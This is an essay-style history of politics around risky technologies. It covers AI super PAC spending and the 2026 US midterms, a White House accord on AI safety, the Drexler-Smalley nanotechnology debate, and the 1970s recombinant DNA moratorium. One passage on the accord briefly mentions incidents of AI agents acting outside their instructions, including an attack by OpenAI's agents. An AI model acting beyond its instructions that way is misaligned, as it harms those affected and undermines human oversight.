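Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed finds $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings. The network includes a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors. It also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which reports Sledge's findings.

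### New York's 12th District

In November 2025, while the RAISE Act still needed Hochul's signature, Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. He was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, where the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the general election. By Stan's figures, the network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million, two-fifths of their total spending on primaries. Fortune (2026) gives $27 million, perhaps because it included allied groups.

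Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had defeated the legislator it targeted, but with Lasher as the nominee, the $8.1 million did not change a vote in Congress.

The real purpose of the attacks on Bores may have been to warn other legislators, as it was for Fairshake. But legislators could see that Bores had attracted almost twice as much money as his attackers spent. He said afterwards that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI". A week after the primary, Public First's parent organisation announced that it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

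Public First's supporters also have little reason to be encouraged by the race. They outspent the industry by nearly two to one, and Bores still lost. He was one of several well-known candidates and might have done worse without their help, but one primary is not enough to tell.

By October Leading the Future was in trouble with its donors. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that it had received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, and the investor Ron Conway regretted giving at all. As in Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's employees had overruled one of its leaders without formal power to do so. The network's later spending had strayed far from its purpose and included $200,000 to help a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim plainly favours regulation,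 but the filings and the withdrawn gift do not depend on his opinion.

### The results in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026 and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Leading the Future, according to Gage, entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. In South Carolina's Senate race it backed Graham, a Republican, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network finished with more than $20 million unspent.

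Most of its candidates did win, because most were in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same pattern at Fairshake, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. A network's overall win rate is therefore very weak evidence of its influence.

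The Democrats Public First supported did better than the Republicans. The winning Democrats included Wiener, who will take Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who sponsored his state's broad AI law. Four of the Republicans lost, and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Two newer groups openly campaigned against the AI industry's allies. Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic strategists, attacked six Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on teachers' unions and AI company employees, opposed five candidates in the general election. All of their targets lost. Gage reports this as "11 for 11", but the groups opposed ten people, because both attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate despite $64 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

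Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need. The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua, Urbana and three others banned all data centres.

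These measures changed local law, though some of those in Illinois were only advisory. They probably make national hostility look greater than it is, because such questions tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. But opinion had also shifted more widely. Brookings notes that a September 2025 poll found Americans evenly split on data centres. By October 2026, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more.

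### How much of this was about AI?

The campaigners' results are hard to separate from a strong year for Democrats. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the outcome largely to voters' exhaustion with Trump, citing a survey in all fifty states. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that the economy was voters' main concern and that they preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration.

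Public First's record is the best evidence that party mattered more than AI money. The network backed candidates in both parties with the same aims, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. Party also makes the "11 for 11" look weaker, because nine of the ten defeated candidates were Republicans, and most of any nine vulnerable Republicans would have lost in such a year.

Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles congressman, was the only Democrat among the ten, so a swing to the Democrats cannot explain his defeat. But his is a single case, and voters may have had other reasons to remove him.

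Polls on AI seem to contradict one another. In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Earlier in the year, an Ipsos pollster told The Verge that when people were asked what was on their minds, AI was not near the top of the list, "at least not yet". Ipsos also found that more than 60 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted its development to slow down.

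Both findings can be true. Voters who are asked an open question and give one answer may choose prices or immigration over AI, whereas voters asked about each issue in turn can call half a dozen of them major. The exit poll also grouped AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their effect on electricity bills, so some of the 56 per cent may have been thinking about the cost of living. There were also several months of alarming news about AI between the two surveys. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that AI had become one of many things voters cared about and that very few of them wanted less regulation of it.

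### The populists

Neither of the two original camps had done the most to make AI an election issue. Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that Public First and Leading the Future had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertisements that largely avoided the subject. In Texas, funds with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $2.8 million on at least seven candidates by April, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Both networks were trying to win allies in Congress, which did not require voters to think about AI.

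The people who did talk about it were populists, who object to AI because of jobs, electricity bills, water, noise and the power of a few rich men. Gage distinguishes them from the AI safety movement, which thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic whoever owns it, while the populists think the problem is who controls it. The populists therefore had no reason to seek Republican partners with Anthropic's money, and set out to make taking the industry's money embarrassing.

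They also had allies on the right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists Senator Josh Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah among Republicans who want limits on children's use of chatbots or on data centres. In August 2026, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* described scattered local protests becoming a national, bipartisan movement, with candidates in both parties rushing to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted. According to PBS News, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee called data centres a sleeper issue of the election.

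Democrats were quicker to use it. They ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for Congress or governor, according to a Semafor count quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Late in the campaign, Leading the Future responded to the populists' agenda by setting up a fund to support candidates who favour data centres.

The populists largely set the agenda of the 2026 campaign, and the AI safety movement benefited without controlling it. The two groups overlap most in people such as Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate. He called AI an existential crisis, proposed a ban on superintelligence, and tied both to jobs and prices. But a town that bans a data centre does little about the danger Yudkowsky fears, because the company can build elsewhere. And someone worried mainly about electricity bills may be satisfied once the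 company agrees to pay for its own power.

### The White House Accord

Before they voted, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. Trump had earlier revoked Biden's order and told his lawyers to sue the states, but he was now asking companies for safety measures.

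The timing makes it unlikely that the election caused the accord, though the campaign may have contributed. The accord followed months of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions, including the attack by OpenAI's agents, and came in the same month that Amodei called for outside evaluators. According to Hashim and Irwin, a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, met in October and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The AI safety movement had focused on those subjects since Bletchley, while jobs and electricity bills had dominated the campaign.

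On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. California's legislators had cut outside audits from SB 53 the year before, so the companies have now promised to do something the industry had resisted as a legal requirement. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

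## Nanotechnology: how its first promoters lost control of the subject

The extropians took their hopes for nanotechnology, and much of their fear of it, from Eric Drexler, who had campaigned for space colonies in the 1970s before he turned to very small machines. In 1981 he proposed building complex structures by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the word "nanotechnology" widely known. The website Fourmilab credits him with coining it, though a Japanese paper had used "nano-technology" in another sense in 1974.

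The book's central idea was the "assembler", a robot the size of a bacterium that would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a growing structure so that a bond formed only there. Chemists normally mix their ingredients and let random motion bring the molecules together. An assembler would position the molecules itself and push them together to supply any energy the reaction still needed. Drexler's followers call this mechanosynthesis, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains.

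A single assembler would take far too long to make anything large enough to see, so Drexler wanted it to copy itself first. He imagined a machine that could do so in 1,000 seconds. If every copy also copied itself at that rate, one machine would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. The cheap goods and long lives he promised depended on this doubling, but it also made assemblers dangerous. A replicator that carried its own instructions, moved about and fed on living matter might not stop until it had eaten everything, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler described self-copying assemblers and thinking machines as basic dangers to humanity and all other life.

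Drexler promoted nanotechnology and warned about it for the same reason. According to Foresight International's review of his book *Engines of Creation*, he argued that competition drives technology forward and nobody can slow it, so people must get better at foreseeing where it leads.

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to do that. It held conferences for researchers who wanted to build molecular machines. At one of them, a speaker warned that self-replicating factories could set off an arms race in which each side felt pressed to strike first. A book on the institute's website proposed "limited assemblers", which could make approved products but not copies of themselves. In its chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle says that self-replicating systems "can and should be appropriately regulated". In 1999 the institute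 sponsored a workshop that drafted safety guidelines, including a ban on replicators able to survive in the wild. The institute's community therefore both promoted the technology and worried about its dangers. Drexler also belonged to the extropians, and Merkle, like Max More, promoted cryonics.

*Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), an article in the *Whole Earth Review*, described Drexler's following as a "cult". But until 2000 there was little federal money to compete for.

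### Federal money and Joy's warning

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The initiative coordinates research funded by federal agencies but awards no grants itself. By 2005 eleven agencies were reporting about $1.1 billion a year in funding, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review requested by Congress. Officials defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. That definition could include much existing chemistry and materials science, and it did not require anyone to build an assembler.

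In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed dangers that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials or large plants. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research.

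Joy had spoken at the Foresight Institute's first conference in 1989. He wrote that *Engines of Creation* had made him feel good about nanotechnology, and that on rereading it he was dismayed by how little he remembered of its section on dangers. A conversation with Ray Kurzweil in 1998 had prompted his worry. But he broke with Drexler over whether to give up the research. Drexler thought that doing so would leave it to whichever country was least careful.

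The chemist Richard Smalley had also come to nanotechnology through Drexler's book, and later told Drexler that reading it in 1991 was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, and became the initiative's best-known scientific champion. By late 2000 he was calling Drexler's warnings a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare the country away from the research.

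Smalley had scientific objections to assemblers, which he published in *Scientific American* in September 2001, and a political one. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that he thought speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. He cited Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* as signs of how fast such ideas had spread. His sincerity about the chemistry is not in doubt, but his concern for public support gave him a reason to want assemblers to be impossible.

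### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter in the spring of 2003, and on 1 December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter with three replies. They first argued over Smalley's claim that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom near a reaction. Smalley had written that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered that no design of his had such fingers. Atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while the molecule reacts, so a machine needs to hold only the molecule. Enzymes have no such fingers, and neither do ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells.

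Smalley welcomed this as an admission that fingers would never work, and turned to the comparison with enzymes. He wrote that enzymes need water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything that water destroys, and that biology cannot make steel, copper or crystalline silicon. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded people for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and robot arms, rather than a liquid, would bring the parts together, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in position.

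Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He wrote that two molecules pushed together will react, but usually not in the way the builder wants. The desired reaction requires something to guide many atoms at once along a particular path, as the body of an enzyme does. Drexler had said that a builder could choose other conditions or another product when a reaction went wrong, but Smalley suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

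Smalley then claimed that Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy showed he "implicitly" agreed the idea could not work, which did not follow. He ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. He had read the thirty best of their essays on being a "nanogeek", and nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote.

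Both sides claimed to have won the debate. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group allied with Drexler, concluded that Smalley had failed to show why assemblers could not work, according to KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003). The Foresight Institute announced that Smalley now accepted that assemblers with enzyme-like tools could work. This was misleading, because he had accepted this only for assemblers that work in water, which he thought could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology".

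Experiments support Drexler against Smalley's objection about fingers. In 2000 a group led by Saw-Wai Hla carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, a needle that can detect and move single atoms. Australian researchers later used such a needle to help place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The National Research Council cited both experiments in its 2006 review and saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter atom by atom. The review also weakened Smalley's objection about water by noting that engineers had modified biological systems to work in conditions far outside those of a living cell.

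His doubt about the length of the list has held up much better. The microscope experiments were slow and used only a few reactions on specially prepared surfaces. In 2013 chemists led by David Leigh in Manchester made an artificial molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in a set order, but it works in solution and takes hours to form each bond. It resembles a crude ribosome more than one of Drexler's factories, and nobody has built an assembler.

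### The study that changed its subject

While the two men were arguing, Congress was deciding whether to order a study of the question. Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Mike Honda had introduced a nanotechnology bill in February 2003. In April, the House Science Committee heard witnesses on nanotechnology's social effects, including Kurzweil and Peterson, who asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for his goal, was feasible. The committee added one to the bill. The House version, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, would have had the National Academy of Sciences identify the main technical barriers and try to reach a consensus on feasibility. If the academy found molecular manufacturing feasible, it was to estimate a date for commercial production and recommend a research agenda.

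The House passed the bill in May. The final version, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. It became law on 3 December, two days after the magazine printed the exchange.

In self-assembly, molecules form a stable pattern without anyone placing them, as water molecules do when water freezes. Manufacturers already used it to make membranes and medical sensors. The National Research Council pointed out that self-assembly cannot make very complicated things, because it has no way to correct errors. If one joining step in a million goes wrong, a product that needs a million steps will come out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one that needs ten million steps about once in 22,000 attempts. Congress had therefore asked whether a process that everyone knew worked was feasible, and had stopped asking about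 the machines that might overcome its limits.

At first this looked like a mistake. Nanobot (2003), a blog by the journalist Howard Lovy, quoted the consultants Tim Harper and Paul Holister, who assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers. Holister soon changed his mind, and *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Rawstern, 2003) collected the statements that persuaded him and others. Nathan Tinker, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, told Lovy that the Alliance's leaders had warned the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the committee handling the bill, about a "troublesome section" on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines. The leaders wanted the government to back technologies likely to have a market within about fifteen years.

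Lovy disliked the alliance, but the alliance itself boasted in its newsletter that the law, unlike earlier drafts, had no "elaborate feasibility study of Drexler style molecular manufacturing". Its head, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study, and told a reporter that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". There is strong evidence that the alliance lobbied against the study, but only McCain's staff could say whether the lobbying was decisive.

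The editing was uneven, and Congress still told the National Research Council to consider standards for "self-replicating nanoscale machines" and their release into nature, as well as for the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The law also called for attention to AI "which exceeds human capacity". The House had asked about the distribution of molecular manufacturing as well, but the final law left that out. Officials therefore had to consider rules for self-replicating machines without first finding out whether anyone could build them.

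The council's committee looked at the wider question anyway. It held a workshop in February 2005 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would eventually achieve. Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but few experiments had tested them, and the committee said they did not amount to a research plan. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. A committee working from the House's text might well have reached the same verdict, but it would have had to list each barrier, and Drexler's supporters could have used that list to ask for funds.

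Drexler's ideas helped to sell a programme that left him out. The 2003 act authorised about $3.68 billion for five civilian agencies from 2005 to 2008, most of it for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and set none aside for assemblers. The New Atlantis argued in early 2004 that politicians still believed they were funding Drexler's revolution, and quoted Representative Michael Burgess on moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication".

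### From runaway machines to toxic particles

The word "nanotechnology" now covered powders, coatings and carbon tubes, and the debate about its risks moved to those products. According to the House Science Committee, witnesses at the April 2003 hearing had said that the danger of self-replicating systems was well in the future and had asked for tests of materials already in laboratories. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency refocused its nanotechnology research on whether the new materials were poisonous. Its authorised share of the funding was just under $25 million over four years, less than 1 per cent of the total authorised. The National Research Council found some evidence of harm in laboratory animals but called the data inconclusive. It recommended more research and, in the meantime, some precautions for workers.

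There was a good case for putting particles ahead of assemblers. Workers were breathing in particles in 2005, and nobody had built an assembler. Toxicologists could test particles and regulators could set limits on them, but no agency knew how to regulate a machine that did not exist. The industry was comfortable with the change. Modzelewski called the health questions "grave and serious" and said that the industry avoided mixing them with the "comic relief" of Drexler's writings. The narrower agenda left out the military danger of molecular manufacturing, which Drexler had come to think more urgent than grey goo.

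Drexler said so in June 2004, in a paper written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) describes their proposal to replace free-floating robots with simple arms fixed inside a larger factory that could not move around on its own. An arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, and the factory could run only on purified chemicals. Runaway replicators remained physically possible, but someone would have to build them deliberately and with great difficulty. Phoenix and Drexler thought a factory that could make weapons in unprecedented quantity was the more serious threat.

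Drexler gave up less than the headline suggested. Years earlier, his supporters had proposed machines that could not copy themselves, and in the exchange with Smalley he had already described factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The new factories could still make more factories, so the doubling in his 1986 calculation was still possible, and the fear of an arms race remained. He dropped only the claim that an accident might start the doubling. The change came six months after the law had passed, too late to make him respectable to the people who had written it.

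Worried employees left AI companies and raised money for laboratories of their own, whereas in nanotechnology the people with money pushed out those who had both promoted the technology and warned about it. Drexler's promises and his warnings both rested on the claim that assemblers were possible. By denying it, Smalley and the trade association could dismiss the danger without arguing about how large it was. They also had to give up the promises, but they could do without them because they had other products to sell and a definition of nanotechnology that included those products.

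Drexler's side was easy to push out because it had theory but very few experiments. Chemists might have ignored him even if Joy and Crichton had never frightened anyone, but indifference would not explain why a trade association went to a senator's office to get a study removed, or why Smalley wrote about schoolchildren in his last letter. Drexler later joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford, where in 2019 he published a long report on how to make superhuman AI safe.

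## Genetic engineering: from a shared moratorium to rival camps, 1973 to 1982

The biologists who disagreed over genetic engineering in the 1970s already had a working technique, whereas Drexler and Smalley argued over a machine that nobody had built. Some of the technique's inventors had been the first to warn of its dangers.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. They usually put it into a bacterium on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the bacterium copies as it multiplies, so one altered cell grows into a colony carrying the foreign gene.

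The first worry arose in a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus from monkeys, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the class, feared that an escaped strain might spread a cancer gene through the population, and he pressed Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter.

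Mertz had another reason for giving up, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). When she was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the biologist Ethan Signer had asked her class who would decide how to use gene manipulation, and on whom. She came to think that society, not scientists, should decide. In June 1972 she found an easy way to join SV40 to a plasmid, and she sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria. People in one laboratory were therefore worried about both escaping germs and control of the technology years before the public heard of either concern. The scientists' later meetings dealt almost entirely with the germs.

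### The pause and the Asilomar rules

In January 1973 Berg and others held a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Francis Black of Yale told them that a cure for cancer might justify even five or ten deaths. Berg also had his own staff tested. All of them had antibodies to SV40, so they had already been exposed to the virus, though nobody had fallen ill.

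Two months later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the result. Their method built on Mertz's and was so simple that, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg said it "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Boyer described the experiment that June at a conference on nucleic acids. Younger scientists there raised objections, and the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel.

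The academy put Berg in charge. By the time his panel met in April 1974, his student John Morrow had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put a frog gene into *E. coli*, and had told Berg only afterward. Berg was also getting calls from scientists who wanted his materials for experiments whose dangers they had not thought about.

On 26 July 1974 the panel published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which became known as the Berg letter. The panel asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The panel also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research,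 to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

The eleven signers included James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, as well as Boyer and Cohen. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

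About 150 scientists, with some lawyers and reporters, met at Asilomar in late February 1975 to decide how to end the moratorium. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported the meeting's conclusion that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They proposed four levels of containment.

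| Level of risk | An experiment at this level | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Putting frog genes into the safest available bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Putting mammal genes into bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Gloves; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards |
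| High | Giving a very virulent human germ resistance to another useful drug | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of waste and exhaust air |

The organisers ranked mammal genes as needing more containment than frog genes because they thought the DNA of warm-blooded animals was more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people, the fear that had started the dispute. They relied most on biological barriers, meaning bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, proposed disabling a common laboratory strain, *E. coli* K12, to provide such a barrier. Some experiments remained off limits, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous germs. The organisers acknowledged that all of these levels were guesses and expected to move experiments up or down as they learned more.

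They did not reach agreement easily. Watson now wanted the pause lifted whether or not there were guidelines. Stanley Falkow, a plasmid specialist, complained that the virologists had put the strictest prohibitions on people who worked with microbes. On the last evening, several lawyers warned the scientists that they could be held personally liable for an accident. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, which nearly everyone accepted in the morning.

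David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers, had opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. Neither was new. In 1971 the biologist and ethicist Leon Kass had called in *Science* for political control of such research, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* notes. The organisers had considered inviting Signer, but did not after he proposed to talk about eugenics and who directs research. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was a decision for society.

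The formal discussions did not cover commerce either, though it was the most pressing of the subjects left out. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford had applied for a patent on their technique. Berg knew, and feared that publicity would derail the talks on safety. According to Yi, Stanford administrators worried about how it would look to file for a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". When Robert Helling, who had worked on the first cloning experiments, asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

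### From the laboratory to the city council

The NIH's advisory committee, made up mainly of biomedical researchers, turned the Asilomar statement into rules, which the agency issued on 23 June 1976 (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). The rules ranked laboratories from P1, with hardly any physical barriers, to P4, the most secure. They applied only to scientists funded by the agency, so they did not cover private companies.

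The same evening, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, questioned scientists in public about whether Harvard should be allowed to do this work. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its biologists objected. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected. George Wald, a Nobel laureate in her department, also opposed the research, while Mark Ptashne, another Harvard biologist, defended it. At MIT, Jonathan King opposed Baltimore. These people shared buildings, students and funders. Most of them agreed that an accident was possible, but they disagreed about whether scientists could be trusted to judge the danger of their own work.

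The critics' main organisation was Science for the People, a left-wing group that grew out of the Vietnam War protests. It had told the Asilomar participants in an open letter that they could not settle the matter without the public. In early 1976 its members at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, students and others, and found poor training and too few clean places to eat. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) argues that this changed the subject from national research policy to public health in a particular city. The change mattered legally because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to stop anything that might injure their residents' health. Baumgartner and Jones would call this a change of venue. Critics who could not get into Asilomar and had little hope of persuading the NIH found a local body that could ban the work outright.

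The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up the issue after one of his secretaries noticed an article about it in a local newspaper. He had baited Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He spoke of Frankenstein, but he also asked, reasonably, why the work should be done in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. King testified that the last person he would trust with his health was an expert who insisted there was no danger. On the other side, Berg (1976) wrote to the council on 2 July, introducing himself as a pioneer of the method and one of the first to worry about it.

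On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments needing P3 or P4 laboratories, and set up a citizens' board to study them. In *Current Opinion* (1976), Science for the People complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides, and that the moratorium did not cover work in ordinary laboratories, which might be more dangerous because it was not contained. The group wanted a national halt to all experiments, including commercial and military ones, that joined genes from organisms not known to exchange them in nature.

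Eight residents, none of whom did laboratory research, sat on the review board. They included a nun, an engineer, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar at Tufts University who sympathised with Science for the People. They visited laboratories, staged a debate between Baltimore and Wald, and heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

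In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the work proceed in P3 laboratories under the NIH rules. It added that P3 experiments must use a type of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory, and that researchers' health must be monitored. The board left the "philosophical issues" out of its report as beyond its remit, much as Baltimore had at Asilomar. Both sides praised the report. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Wald credited the board with "sober judgement", while the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, who favoured the research, objected only to the rule about weak bacteria.

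The council turned the recommendations into law in February after rejecting Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The ordinance prohibited P4 work and applied the rules to private laboratories as well as federally funded ones. It also created a committee to oversee all such research in the city. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who steered the ordinance through, thought a ban would only drive scientists to work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. Baltimore was still unhappy because the ordinance forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote to MIT's provost.

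### The first worriers against Congress

Other towns began to consider their own rules, and Congress took up the subject. In early 1977, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed a resolution to enforce the NIH guidelines with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have set up a national commission to license and inspect laboratories. By 1978, members had introduced 16 bills.

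Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers had urged Congress that spring to set uniform national rules, because they feared a different rule in every city. But they turned against Kennedy's version, which required that six of the eleven commissioners had never worked professionally in biological research. A milder House bill left regulation to a government department advised by a committee.

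By the summer the scientists who had first raised concerns were leading the opposition to legislation. Berg told Congress that such controls would discourage young scientists, and wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Cohen also worked against legislation. At two summer conferences 277 scientists signed protests, including 137 specialists in nucleic acids, whose 1973 conference had asked for an expert panel. Some opponents compared the bills to the Soviet Union's destruction of genetics under Stalin. In *Legislating the Laboratories*, a *New York Times* account of the campaign, Sullivan thought the comparison questionable because the aim was "not to decree what is true but what is safe".

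Watson went furthest, calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and himself a "jackass" for having signed the letter. He argued his case in the *New Republic* in *In Defense of DNA* (Watson, 1977), and the next year wrote *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly* (Watson, 1978). Most of the other signers never disowned the pause. When a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted the pause, he said that it had been right at the time and that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

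New evidence had given them reasons to change their minds. In July 1977, after a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, about 50 specialists reported that inserting DNA into *E. coli* K12 in a laboratory could not turn it into an epidemic germ. Tests on human volunteers suggested that such bacteria could not establish themselves outside the laboratory. Curtiss had also made a version of the strain that could multiply only under special conditions.

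The critics had not changed their minds. Wald joined environmentalists in the Coalition for Responsible Genetics, which argued that commercial interests would undermine the guidelines. At an academy forum in March 1977, protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin chanted "we will not be cloned." Signer told the same television audience as Berg that the issue was whether anyone should do such work at all, a question the tests at Falmouth could not settle.

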